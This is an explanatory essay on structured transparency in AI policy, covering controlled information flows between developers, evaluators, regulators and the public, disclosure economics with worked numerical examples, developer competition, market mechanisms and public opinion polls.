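# Structured transparency in AI: reconciling public and commercial interests

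## What structured transparency is

Structured transparency is a way of sharing sensitive information under enforced rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they may do with it. Researchers first developed the idea for personal data and government surveillance. In AI policy, it could help resolve a dispute between the companies that build advanced models (the developers) and the people those models affect.

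The public wants to know whether a model is safe and how people are using it, including within the company that developed it. Developers fear that anything they tell the public will also reach their competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models, and least of all about models that companies use only internally. It also describes some limits on disclosure as necessary to protect trade secrets.

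A developer could end the dispute by publishing everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and determine how the model behaves). Anyone could then examine the model, but they could also copy it, sell it, or strip out its safeguards. Full secrecy keeps the model from competitors but leaves the public to rely on the developer's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this to companies "checking their own homework", an approach with a patchy record in other industries. They don't think publication alone would be enough either, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

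*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that developers can often publish general facts about a risk without weakening security, especially if someone has already demonstrated the risk in other models. Structured transparency is for harder cases, where the public has good reason to want a fact checked but the developer has good reason to withhold the evidence.

### The definition

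The definition in use comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it conforms to predetermined standards about who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with it. The paper's shorter version is that the system "enforces a desired information flow". An information flow is particular information passing from a sender to a recipient under stated conditions.

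Structured transparency comes in degrees, and measuring the degree requires first stating the standards. Trask and colleagues use voting to show the difference between setting standards and finding a way to meet them. The designers of an election might want every vote to count and the total to be public, while nobody learns how anyone else voted. The secret ballot is a means to those ends.

Some information flows are much harder to control than others. Sending a message privately is fairly easy, since an envelope or encryption hides it from the carrier. A service is harder, because a doctor or a film-recommendation site normally needs access to your information to be useful. Control is even harder when the party doing the computing wants to learn something for itself, such as an average over many people or the identity of one suspect. Outside testing of AI models falls in this last group.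 The evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims) has to learn a fact by running a computation on something it may not be allowed to see.

### Where the idea came from

Ben Garfinkel, later one of Trask's co-authors, set out an early form of the idea in a 2018 talk on surveillance. In his example, a police officer faces a bag that may hold a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog that never makes a mistake, the officer can learn only whether the bag holds a bomb, and the bag's owner can hear for themselves whether the dog barked.

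Software can do something similar with records. In another of Garfinkel's examples, the police know that one person robbed three banks and want to find anyone who made a phone call near all three. The old method is to collect tens of thousands of people's records from nearby phone masts and search them. A cryptographic method from 2014 returns only the names that appear in the records for all three banks, perhaps one or two.

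Trask and colleagues credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, a researcher on the long-term effects of technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2019 when discussing surveillance strong enough to stop individuals from causing mass destruction. He worried that such a system would be very useful to a tyrant. Under structured transparency, several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. Bostrom left open how likely anyone was to achieve this in practice.

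The mechanisms can be simple. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) lists redaction, limits on the number of queries and filters on their content among the building blocks. It also gives a precedent from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites, with controls on how often they came and what they could see. Neither side trusted the other, and both kept many secrets despite the inspections.

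Structured transparency draws on an older idea, contextual integrity, which is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately for the setting. Five parameters fully describe a flow: the information's subject, sender, recipient, and type, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. When a US resident files a tax return, the resident is both subject and sender, the tax authority is the recipient, the type is income and personal details, and the principle is strict confidentiality. If the authority then gave the same return to a newspaper, it would break that principle.

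The parameters apply to AI too. Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack. If the evaluator sends it in confidence to the developer's security team, the team can fix the fault, but posting the same prompt on a hacking forum does harm. The rule "evaluators may share their findings" would allow both.

### The five components

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components and illustrate them with the example of a letter. The example applies quite well to AI, though it fits imperfectly in places.

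**Input privacy** means that someone can process information without seeing it, as the postal service carries a sealed letter without reading it. In a model test, the developer wants the evaluator to get answers from the model without getting access to its weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test sets private, since a test is of little use once the developer can train a model on the questions. Cryptography and protected areas of computer chips can keep both the weights and the test sets private.

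**Output privacy** concerns what recipients can work out from the information they receive. An envelope doesn't protect a letter from its recipient, so the writer has to leave out anything sensitive. A model's answers can reveal more than they seem to. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes "model stealing", in which a user trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and suggests a cap on queries as one defence. An evaluator's report carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because a competitor or a criminal may learn how a safeguard works from a detailed account of how it failed.

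**Input verification** lets people check where information came from, as a signature shows who wrote a letter. An evaluator needs to know whether the model being tested is the one customers will get. A developer could submit a more cautious version, deliberately or by mistake, and the score would then describe a model that customers don't use. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which applies the 2020 framework to AI, proposes that developers prove to researchers which version they tested.

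**Output verification** is proof that a computation ran as agreed. For a letter, the wax seal serves this purpose by showing that nobody tampered with the letter on its way. Trask and colleagues concede that input and output verification are nearly the same in this example because it involves so little computation. They differ more in a model test, where the evaluator may have the right model and still get a false result if the developer runs the test on its own computers and alters the code. Bluemke and colleagues would extend output verification beyond the test, so that customers could check that the answers they receive come from the model the auditor examined.

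**Flow governance** determines who may change the rules. In the analogy, the letter travels in a safe with a combination lock that only the recipient can open. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because the lock controls who reads the letter, while the difficult question is who may replace the lock. The paper's example of a safe-deposit box that needs several keys comes closer. A developer and an evaluator might agree that neither can cut a test short, widen the access or change what happens to the results without the consent of the other or of a third body.

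Not every information flow needs all five components. The 2020 paper discusses smart electricity meters, whose readings can reveal when people are at home and even which television channel they watch. Trask and colleagues think verification is probably unnecessary there because no party has an incentive to falsify the data. AI developers do have such an incentive. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in firms that compete on speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. The two verification components are therefore nearly indispensable for model tests. They are also the components that most threaten secrecy, because verifying something usually means looking at it.

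### The copy, bundling and recursive oversight problems

Before digital tools, three problems made information flows hard to control, and they remain wherever people rely on paper, contracts and trust.

The copy problem is that once a sender shares information, the recipient can do what they like with it. Courts and public opinion may punish misuse later, but nothing technical prevents it. Openly released model weights are the extreme case. The developer may keep the right to sue anyone who breaks the licence, as Bluemke and colleagues note, but it may never hear of the breach and cannot stop it.

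The bundling problem is that it is often hard to share one fact without revealing others. A doorman needs to know whether a customer is old enough to come in, but a driving licence also shows a name, an address and a height. The customer can't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the doorman needs other details on the card to believe that the date belongs to the customer. Safety results have the same problem. "The model could not help to design a pathogen" means little until the reader knows which version the evaluator tested, how hard the testers tried, and which safeguards were switched on, and the developer wants to keep some of those details private. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information about evaluations rarely includes the precise test conditions.

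Bluemke and colleagues add an edit problem, in which whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on and the recipient can't tell. For AI this may be as serious as the other problems. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, even if no one acts in bad faith.

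A trusted third party can deal with much of this. A tax auditor examines a company's cash flows in detail so that the rest of the country doesn't have to. But the auditor then knows the company's finances in detail, and somebody has to oversee the auditor. This is the recursive oversight problem. An evaluator who worked inside several AI developers could spread sound safety practices among them, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit of auditing, but could also leak confidential information. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This would probably help, but somebody would still have to oversee that body.

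Trask and colleagues propose a more radical answer, in which the right cryptography would let an auditor run specific checks on data they can't read and learn only the results. The doorman would get proof that the customer is over eighteen without seeing the card. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to the US telecommunications agency, says auditors want "access to answers, not data". OpenMined is a non-profit that promotes these tools, and four of the 2020 paper's five authors list it as an affiliation, so both documents are likely to present the tools favourably.

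The approach works when the auditor can state the question in advance, but much oversight doesn't allow that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read governance records and interview staff, and at the highest level of assurance to rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor looking for deception often doesn't know what to ask until something looks odd, and encryption is of little use in an interview. The approach therefore greatly reduces the recursive oversight problem for tests of a model, but hardly at all for inspections of the company that built it.

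### What the framework leaves open

Trask and colleagues write that the copy problem "can never truly be solved", and that arguably it shouldn't be. A person who has learned a fact can repeat it. Technical tools can reduce the number of facts that people have to learn, and law and social pressure have to deal with the rest.

The paper also describes the tools as "morally agnostic". A company could have every privacy component in place, training an algorithm on people's online activity with perfect encryption and never seeing a single person's data, and then use the results to manipulate those same people. The paper raises the question "ideal for whom?" about any ideal information flow but does not try to answer it. Communities with different values will want different flows, so the paper covers only the means of enforcing a flow that somebody has already chosen.

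That restriction is reasonable in a technical paper, but for AI it means that an arrangement can count as structured transparency even if the public learns nothing. For example, a contract might give an evaluator access to a model for a week and require the evaluator to report only to the developer. The contract sets standards about who knows what and when, and it enforces them if both sides comply, so it fully meets the definition. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warns that developers may be able to avoid accountability under new US state laws by claiming trade secrets. A developer's offer of structured transparency therefore can't be judged without knowing who wrote the rules.

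### Structured access

Structured transparency governs what people can know about a system. It is easy to confuse with structured access, which, as Shevlane defines it, governs what they can do with the system. Structured access means letting people use a model in controlled ways without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it.

An AI model is both a file, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through a web interface from 2020. Approved customers could use it to write text, but the file stayed on servers they didn't control. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use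 controls by retraining the model or building their own.

Choosing carefully which information to release can work for facts. A state can disclose how many warheads it has without revealing their locations. Shevlane argues that this approach fails for know-how, because there is no point at which a user knows enough to do only the good things. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the complete system.

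The developer can also withdraw access, which largely solves the copy problem for weights. But an evaluator who has found a flaw still knows about it after their login expires, so withdrawing access doesn't solve the problem for knowledge. Using a tool also always teaches the user something about it. In Shevlane's example, an alien who has never seen a car learns a little about how cars work by driving one.

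In AI testing, the two ideas usually appear together. In one arrangement that Shevlane suggests, a researcher sends the developer a program that analyses a model's inner workings, and the developer runs it and returns the results. The researcher uses the model without direct access to it and learns a limited set of facts about it.

An obvious objection to structured transparency is that it gives power to the developer, who controls access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He also argues that open release spreads power less widely than people assume, because it lets each user do what they like with a model but gives them no say over what anyone else does. Both points seem right, but governments and independent bodies mostly haven't set the terms so far. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited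 access to models, limited information and little time.

### The parties

The *public* here includes people who use AI, people who are merely affected by it, and the investors and insurers who must price its risks. Their position is weak because they bear the consequences, seldom help draw up the arrangement, and generally receive a summary.

The *developer* holds nearly all the information and has mixed reasons for withholding it. Some secrecy protects everyone, such as withholding details of how a model might assist with biological or chemical weapons. Some protects revenue, and some may protect only the company's reputation. Outsiders can't tell from a refusal to disclose which reason applies, and this is a large part of why an independent person should examine the information.

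*Rivals* are not party to the agreement, but they still influence its terms because a developer has to assume they will read whatever it publishes. They are also developers, and they guard their own secrets from the first company in the same way.

The *evaluator* may be a firm, a non-profit, a university group or a government institute. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Evaluators have interests beyond keeping their test questions secret. They depend on developers for access and sometimes for payment, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

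The last party is the *regulator*, which can make a voluntary arrangement mandatory. There is disagreement about how far it should override trade secrets. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect special exceptions to trade-secrets law to be uncertain and ineffective, and would prefer to involve third parties. Governments may also want to keep their own information secret. In August 2026, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the US administration had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and planned to show the details only to participating companies. Researchers, allied governments and companies that weren't invited would not see them.

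## When sharing information can reconcile public and commercial interests

Developers and the public can have conflicts over facts or over outcomes. In a conflict over facts, they would agree on what to do if both knew the same things. For example, a hospital may not buy a diagnostic model that works because it can't tell whether the model works. In a conflict over outcomes, they would disagree even if both knew everything. An illustrator whose work a model replaces may understand the model perfectly and still not want it released.

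Information alone can settle only conflicts over facts, and it can make conflicts over outcomes worse. For example, a novelist who learns that a developer trained a model on her books without permission has a new reason to sue. Most disputes about AI involve both kinds of conflict, so it helps to ask how much disagreement would remain if everyone knew all the facts. Economists have studied the commercial version of this problem since around 1980, and their early answer was optimistic.

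### Unravelling

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a monopolist who knows the quality of its product and sells to customers it will never meet again. Although such a seller has as strong a motive to mislead as any, Grossman showed that it can't mislead rational customers if it is allowed to stay silent but not to lie.

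His example is a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers always assume the lowest number the label allows, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose their numbers, which leads buyers to expect fewer apples from those who stay silent, so sellers with the next-fullest boxes disclose too, and so on down to the empty box.

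Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase.

Unravelling depends on several conditions that AI developers often don't meet. If they always did, a ban on lying would be enough, because the public would treat a developer that published no results on biological weapons as if its model had failed the test, and every developer with a tolerable result would hurry to publish it.

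One condition is that outsiders can easily check the claim. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. The claim "our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's.

Another assumption is that buyers can detect concealment. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an AI developer that reports no result may have hidden a bad one or may never have run the test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) discusses a standard model, due to Dye and to Jung and Kwon, in which the sender sometimes has no evidence to show, so a sender with bad news can pretend to have none. In the paper's own model, the sender decides how much evidence to gather, and making that decision visible can backfire because it lets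 the sender commit to learning less. A rule that made AI developers list the tests they had run might therefore discourage them from running tests that could produce bad results, unless it also required specific tests.

Buyers also need enough time and attention to absorb the facts. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of them, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported, but never finds out how bad they are. A developer that publishes only its ten most flattering scores out of a hundred leaves its readers in much the same position.

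### The cost of giving up secrets

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that disclosure costs nothing. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost, which economists often interpret as the commercial value a company loses when competitors read what it discloses (a "proprietary cost").

Grossman's box illustrates the effect. Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely, each apple is worth a dollar, and labelling a box costs the seller $10. Sellers with fewer than about 20 apples now leave their boxes unlabelled. Those boxes hold about ten apples on average, so buyers pay $10 for one. A seller with 20 apples would make the same $10 by labelling the box, after paying for the label. If a label costs more than $50, no seller labels a box, even a full one.

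A developer's silence no longer proves that its model is unsafe, because a developer with a safe model may also stay silent if its secrets are worth more than the sale. In *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, Suijs (1999) combined a fixed disclosure cost with an opponent who can act on the information, and found that full disclosure never occurs in equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone).

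Revealing less can solve part of this problem. Certifiers often measure a precise score, such as 73 out of 100, but report only a "pass". Harbaugh and Rasmusen show in *Coarse Grades* that this can leave the public better informed, because middling firms apply for certificates they would otherwise avoid, and the information gained from these extra applicants outweighs the lost detail. A developer might refuse to have its 73 published next to a rival's 95 but accept a pass. A pass also tells competitors very little about how an AI developer earned it.

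### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer knows whether its model is safe, while the public knows only that the probability is 0.6. Release is worth 100 to the developer either way. The public gains 50 from a safe model and loses 200 from an unsafe one, so if it believes the model is safe with probability *p*, it expects to gain 50*p* − 200(1 − *p*). It breaks even at *p* = 0.8. At 0.6 it expects to lose 50, so it refuses release.

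The example assumes that the public can refuse the model, through customers who don't buy it or a regulator that withholds permission. If the public can't refuse, the developer releases the model without needing to prove anything.

Suppose first that the developer simply says the model is safe. Developers with unsafe models would say the same, so the public's belief stays at 0.6 and the model isn't released. Full disclosure would convince the public, but the developer would lose 120 by revealing its secrets. Even with a safe model, it would end up 20 worse off, so the model again isn't released, although both sides would have gained from its release.

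Now suppose that an evaluator can verify whether a model passes or fails a safety test, at a cost to the developer of 10. A developer with a safe model takes the test and nets 90, and the public gains 50. A developer with an unsafe model doesn't take the test because it would fail. Both sides want what they wanted before, and only the cost of proving safety has changed. Trask and colleagues make a similar claim for privacy technology in general, which they hope will ease the trade-off between using information and exposing it to misuse.

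The price could be much higher than 10. A developer that knows its model is safe would pay up to 100. One that doesn't know has a 60% chance of passing, so it would pay up to 60.

Real tests make mistakes, at rates discussed in a later section. Suppose every model takes the test, all the safe ones pass, and a share *f* of the unsafe ones pass too. If a model passes, the public's belief that it is safe is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*f*), which stays at or above 0.8 until *f* exceeds 37.5%. The gains below are averages over all models, after subtracting the cost of the test.

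| Unsafe models that pass | Belief after a pass | Developer's gain | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 94% | 54 | 22 |
| 25% | 86% | 60 | 10 |
| 37.5% | 80% | 65 | 0 |
| 50% | 75% | no release | no release |

The developer gains more as the test becomes more lenient, until the deal collapses. If it can choose the test, it will want one that passes just under 37.5% of unsafe models, which leaves the public with almost no benefit. In trying to resolve their conflict over facts, the two sides have created a conflict over outcomes, because they now disagree about how strict the test should be.

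The limit is also lower when the test fails some safe models. If it passes only 80% of them, the public can tolerate a pass rate of at most 30% among unsafe ones. Retakes are a bigger problem. A test that passes 20% of unsafe models is good enough if each developer takes it once. But if developers can retake it in private and publish only a pass, about 49% of unsafe models will pass within three independent tries, and the public should stop believing the certificates. Each try costs 10 and offers a 20% chance of winning 100, so a developer with an unsafe model has an incentive to keep trying.

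### When the public already trusts the developer

Now suppose the model is safe with probability 0.9. The public expects to gain 25 from an untested model, so it would accept one. Two quite different equilibria are possible.

In the silent equilibrium, nobody takes the test, the public accepts untested models, and every developer gets 100. If a developer with a safe model paid for the test, it would get only 90 for the same release.

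In the testing equilibrium, the public refuses untested models. Developers with safe models take the test and net 90 instead of nothing, and developers with unsafe models do not take it. The public is right to refuse untested models because they are all unsafe.

The public gains 45 on average in the testing equilibrium and only 25 in the silent one. But no single developer has a reason to start testing, and the public has no reason to refuse a model it expects to benefit from. A mandate could move everyone from silence to testing. No mandate was necessary at a probability of 0.6, because the public's refusal already gave safe developers a reason to prove themselves. Mandatory testing therefore matters most where the public is already inclined to trust developers, which is probably where demand for it is lowest.

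Economists have found several equilibria in richer models too. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), a certifier sets a fee, and the same fee can lead to different amounts of disclosure depending on what everyone expects. Harbaugh and To offer another reason for silence in *False Modesty*. When the audience has some rough information of its own, advertising good news can look like weakness. They found that 33 of 121 academics at universities without doctoral programmes used a formal title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 6 of 128 at universities that had such programmes. A famous AI developer might likewise worry that asking for a safety certificate would suggest it needed one.

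Developers would have a reason to resist the mandate, because requiring everyone to take the test lowers the developer's average gain from 100 to 80. It raises the public's from 25 to 45, so the total stays at 125. On these numbers, the case for a mandate depends on giving more weight to the public's losses than to the developer's, or on harm to people the example leaves out.

### When the facts aren't the problem

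Suppose even a safe model leaves the public 20 worse off, perhaps because people lose their jobs. The public will then oppose its release however safe they believe it is, so even a perfect test is useless on its own. The developer still makes a profit of 90 from a safe, tested model, so it could pay the public anything between 20 and 90 and leave both sides better off. If a safe model leaves the public 150 worse off, the developer can't afford to compensate them, and only a binding rule against release will protect them.

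Paying compensation is harder in practice than in the example. The losers may be scattered across many countries and industries, and the developer has little reason to pay people who can't stop it. Information is still useful for estimating the losses, but an estimate doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

Third parties create a similar problem. Divide the public into customers, who decide whether to buy, and outsiders, who don't. If the model is unsafe, customers lose 200, as before, and outsiders now lose 100. Customers still accept the model when their belief that it is safe reaches 0.8, but if outsiders' losses count too, the threshold should be about 0.86. With the original 0.6 probability that the model is safe, this lowers the highest tolerable pass rate for unsafe models from 37.5% to 25%. If the test passes 30% of them, the developer and its customers both benefit from the deal, but outsiders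 lose more than customers gain.

### Competition between developers

Rivalry can produce a conflict over outcomes even among companies that understand the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the balance shifts towards speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though achieving the goal has negative expected value for them, presumably because each expects a rival to get there if it holds back. Publishing better estimates of the risk wouldn't stop such a race, because the firms already take the risk into account. The paper's remedies instead change the firms' incentives, for example through consolidation,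 regulation of resources, or ways for firms to commit themselves to caution. Shared information can support such commitments, since a promise to slow down is worth little if rivals can't check it.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost.

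Disclosure can speed up a race. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the work they had to do, but also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding the flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses the episode to introduce a model of the problem, but concedes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that rumours of progress can change plans. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

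In Ding's model, a developer finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the world. A warning helps defenders prevent an accident, but it may also make a rival speed up. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may suspect it is falling behind, even though the warning doesn't reveal how advanced the developer is. Advanced developers have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, and they warn less often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others, and each warning has a 61% chance of making the rival accelerate.

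In this model, a small reward for reporting reduces the risk of an accident, but a larger one can increase it. The larger reward raises the two reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then accelerates after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could give warnings. With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because the developer would also suffer from an accident and so wouldn't give a warning that did more harm than good. Ding notes that this argument is weaker when a warning protects the developer's own users but the resulting race endangers other people.

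A confidential channel works much better. If developers can also report to defenders without the rival finding out, the chance that a public warning provokes the rival falls from 61% to 8% at the original reward, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. The sizes of these effects depend on the numbers Ding chose, and the result assumes that confidential reports don't leak. Still, this is a strong argument for structured transparency, because here restricting who hears a warning leads developers to report more of what they find.

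### Investors, insurers and buyers

A developer can ignore the public more easily than it can ignore its investors, insurers and customers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that these groups could push developers towards safety if they had standard information to compare. The four mechanisms they describe are insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' due diligence (the checks they make before investing).

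Their argument starts from the value of an uncertain investment, *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*), where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return might vary, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose an AI project has an expected return of 100 and a spread of 60. An investor with a *λ* of 0.5 values it at 70. If credible test results narrow the spread to 20, the value rises to 90, so a developer should be willing to pay for the tests. These numbers are again hypothetical, but they illustrate how disclosure could be in a company's own interest.

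Standard forms would also help with Milgrom's problem of limited attention. If every developer has to report the same ten results under the same conditions, none can pick its ten best. The results needn't go to everyone. An insurer can examine a developer's test records in confidence and publish only the price of coverage, which harms the developer far less than showing the records to its rivals would.

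Grossman also argues that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers can't check a product's quality but can easily see whether it breaks down, and that a seller who offers only a partial warranty arouses suspicion. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI suppliers have already resorted to unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up their sales. An insurer that backs such a promise has good reason to examine the model closely.

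There are precedents in other industries. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in high-risk areas, owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Large buyers can be just as influential. Suppliers have to meet the US military's standards to get a share of its $916 billion budget. After people found weaknesses in its encryption, the video-call company Zoom brought in outside security firms and later introduced end-to-end encryption.

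The Zoom example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the audits came after the problem was public. Similarly, in the paper's BP case, investors pressed the company to disclose more about its risks after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster had released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Investors and companies can apply the lessons of an oil spill, but if an AI accident were bad enough, nobody would get the chance to.

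Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that *E*(*X*) is a private return, so the formula also leaves out harm to other people unless somebody deliberately adds it. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much damage the company does. Investors may not even be cautious about their own money. The paper says *λ* is low during periods of hype, and an investor who mainly wants to back the winner of a race may be more impressed by signs of speed than by careful testing.

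Insurers find it hard to assess opaque systems, and they rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. If thousands of businesses build on the same few models, a single fault could affect all of them at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could help by passing some extreme losses on to investors. That would spread the cost of a disaster, but it wouldn't necessarily make one less likely.

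Standard disclosures can also mislead. The paper cites a list of 43 questionable research practices that can make AI systems look better than they are, so somebody has to audit the disclosures. Strict procurement rules can keep out smaller companies that can't afford to comply, which protects large developers from competition.

Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Their approach looks most promising where the customer bears the risk, as when a bank buys a model to process loan applications and would lose money from its mistakes. For harm to outsiders, an insurer has little risk to price unless a court can make the developer pay, and the paper lists uncertainty about liability law among the obstacles to a working insurance market.

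## Deciding what the public should be able to know

The worked example in the last section treated the public as one person who would accept a model once it was at least 80% likely to be safe. Real people would set different thresholds. Suppose a patient would gain 200 from a safe model, because it might help to cure her, and lose 200 from an unsafe one. She would accept the model if it was at least 50% likely to be safe. An illustrator who would gain 10 and lose 200 would need that likelihood to be about 95%. A test that leaves everyone 86% sure the model is safe is therefore enough for the patient but not for the illustrator. People also want different facts. The patient may ask how often the model gets a diagnosis wrong, and the illustrator may ask whose pictures the developer trained it on.

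Technical tools can't choose between public and commercial interests. An encrypted test reveals whatever its designers set it up to reveal, so somebody has to decide who should learn what before engineers can build it. Appealing to "the public interest" doesn't help much. Governments and AI companies both promise to serve it, but Cohen and Suzor point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) that the phrase has no agreed definition and that opposing sides in the main disputes about AI can all invoke it.

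### What people tell pollsters

Polls seem to show clear public support for AI testing and disclosure requirements. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% would require developers to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models, including 55% who felt strongly about it. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. In 2025, Gallup also found majority support for independent expert testing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a policy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, found more support for mandatory safety and security standards than for any alternative offered.

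Few people would leave these decisions to developers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate that result. Only 20% trusted the federal government to make these decisions, although 71% wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People apparently want the government to act but don't trust it very much, which is a reason to give information to more than one overseer.

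Independent experts scored highest in Anthropic's survey, at 43%, but people disagree about who counts as independent, so respondents who trust experts in general may not trust the particular ones chosen. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that critics distrust safety organisations that employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff or accept free use of the companies' models. When Anthropic suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible outside evaluator, sceptics objected to financial and personal ties between the two.

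Poll answers about the pace of AI development depend heavily on the question asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and that 39% of all adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Just Capital, a non-profit that rates large US companies, asked about slowing development for a specific purpose. The campaign group Public Citizen lists two other polls, by Fox News and by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

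| Poll | What people chose or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Slowing AI development for safety, as one of their top three actions | 27% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025, listed by Public Citizen | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, reported by Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Just Capital | Pausing or slowing so that each release gets a more careful evaluation | 78% of daily AI users |
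| Fox News, December 2025, listed by Public Citizen | A careful approach to developing AI | 80% |

Anthropic's respondents could choose only three actions from a list, so the 27% figure for slowing down doesn't mean that most people oppose it. More chose legal liability for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Only 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, while 89% supported independent review when Verasight asked about it separately, which suggests that most people like the idea but fewer put it among their top three.

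The polls even disagree about heavy users of AI. Just Capital found that they were the group most in favor of slowing down, while Anthropic found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home were much less inclined than everyone else to slow or stop development. The surveys defined heavy use differently, and Just Capital's question mentioned a benefit of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, describes the public as wanting to slow AI but not stop it, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a more precise summary.

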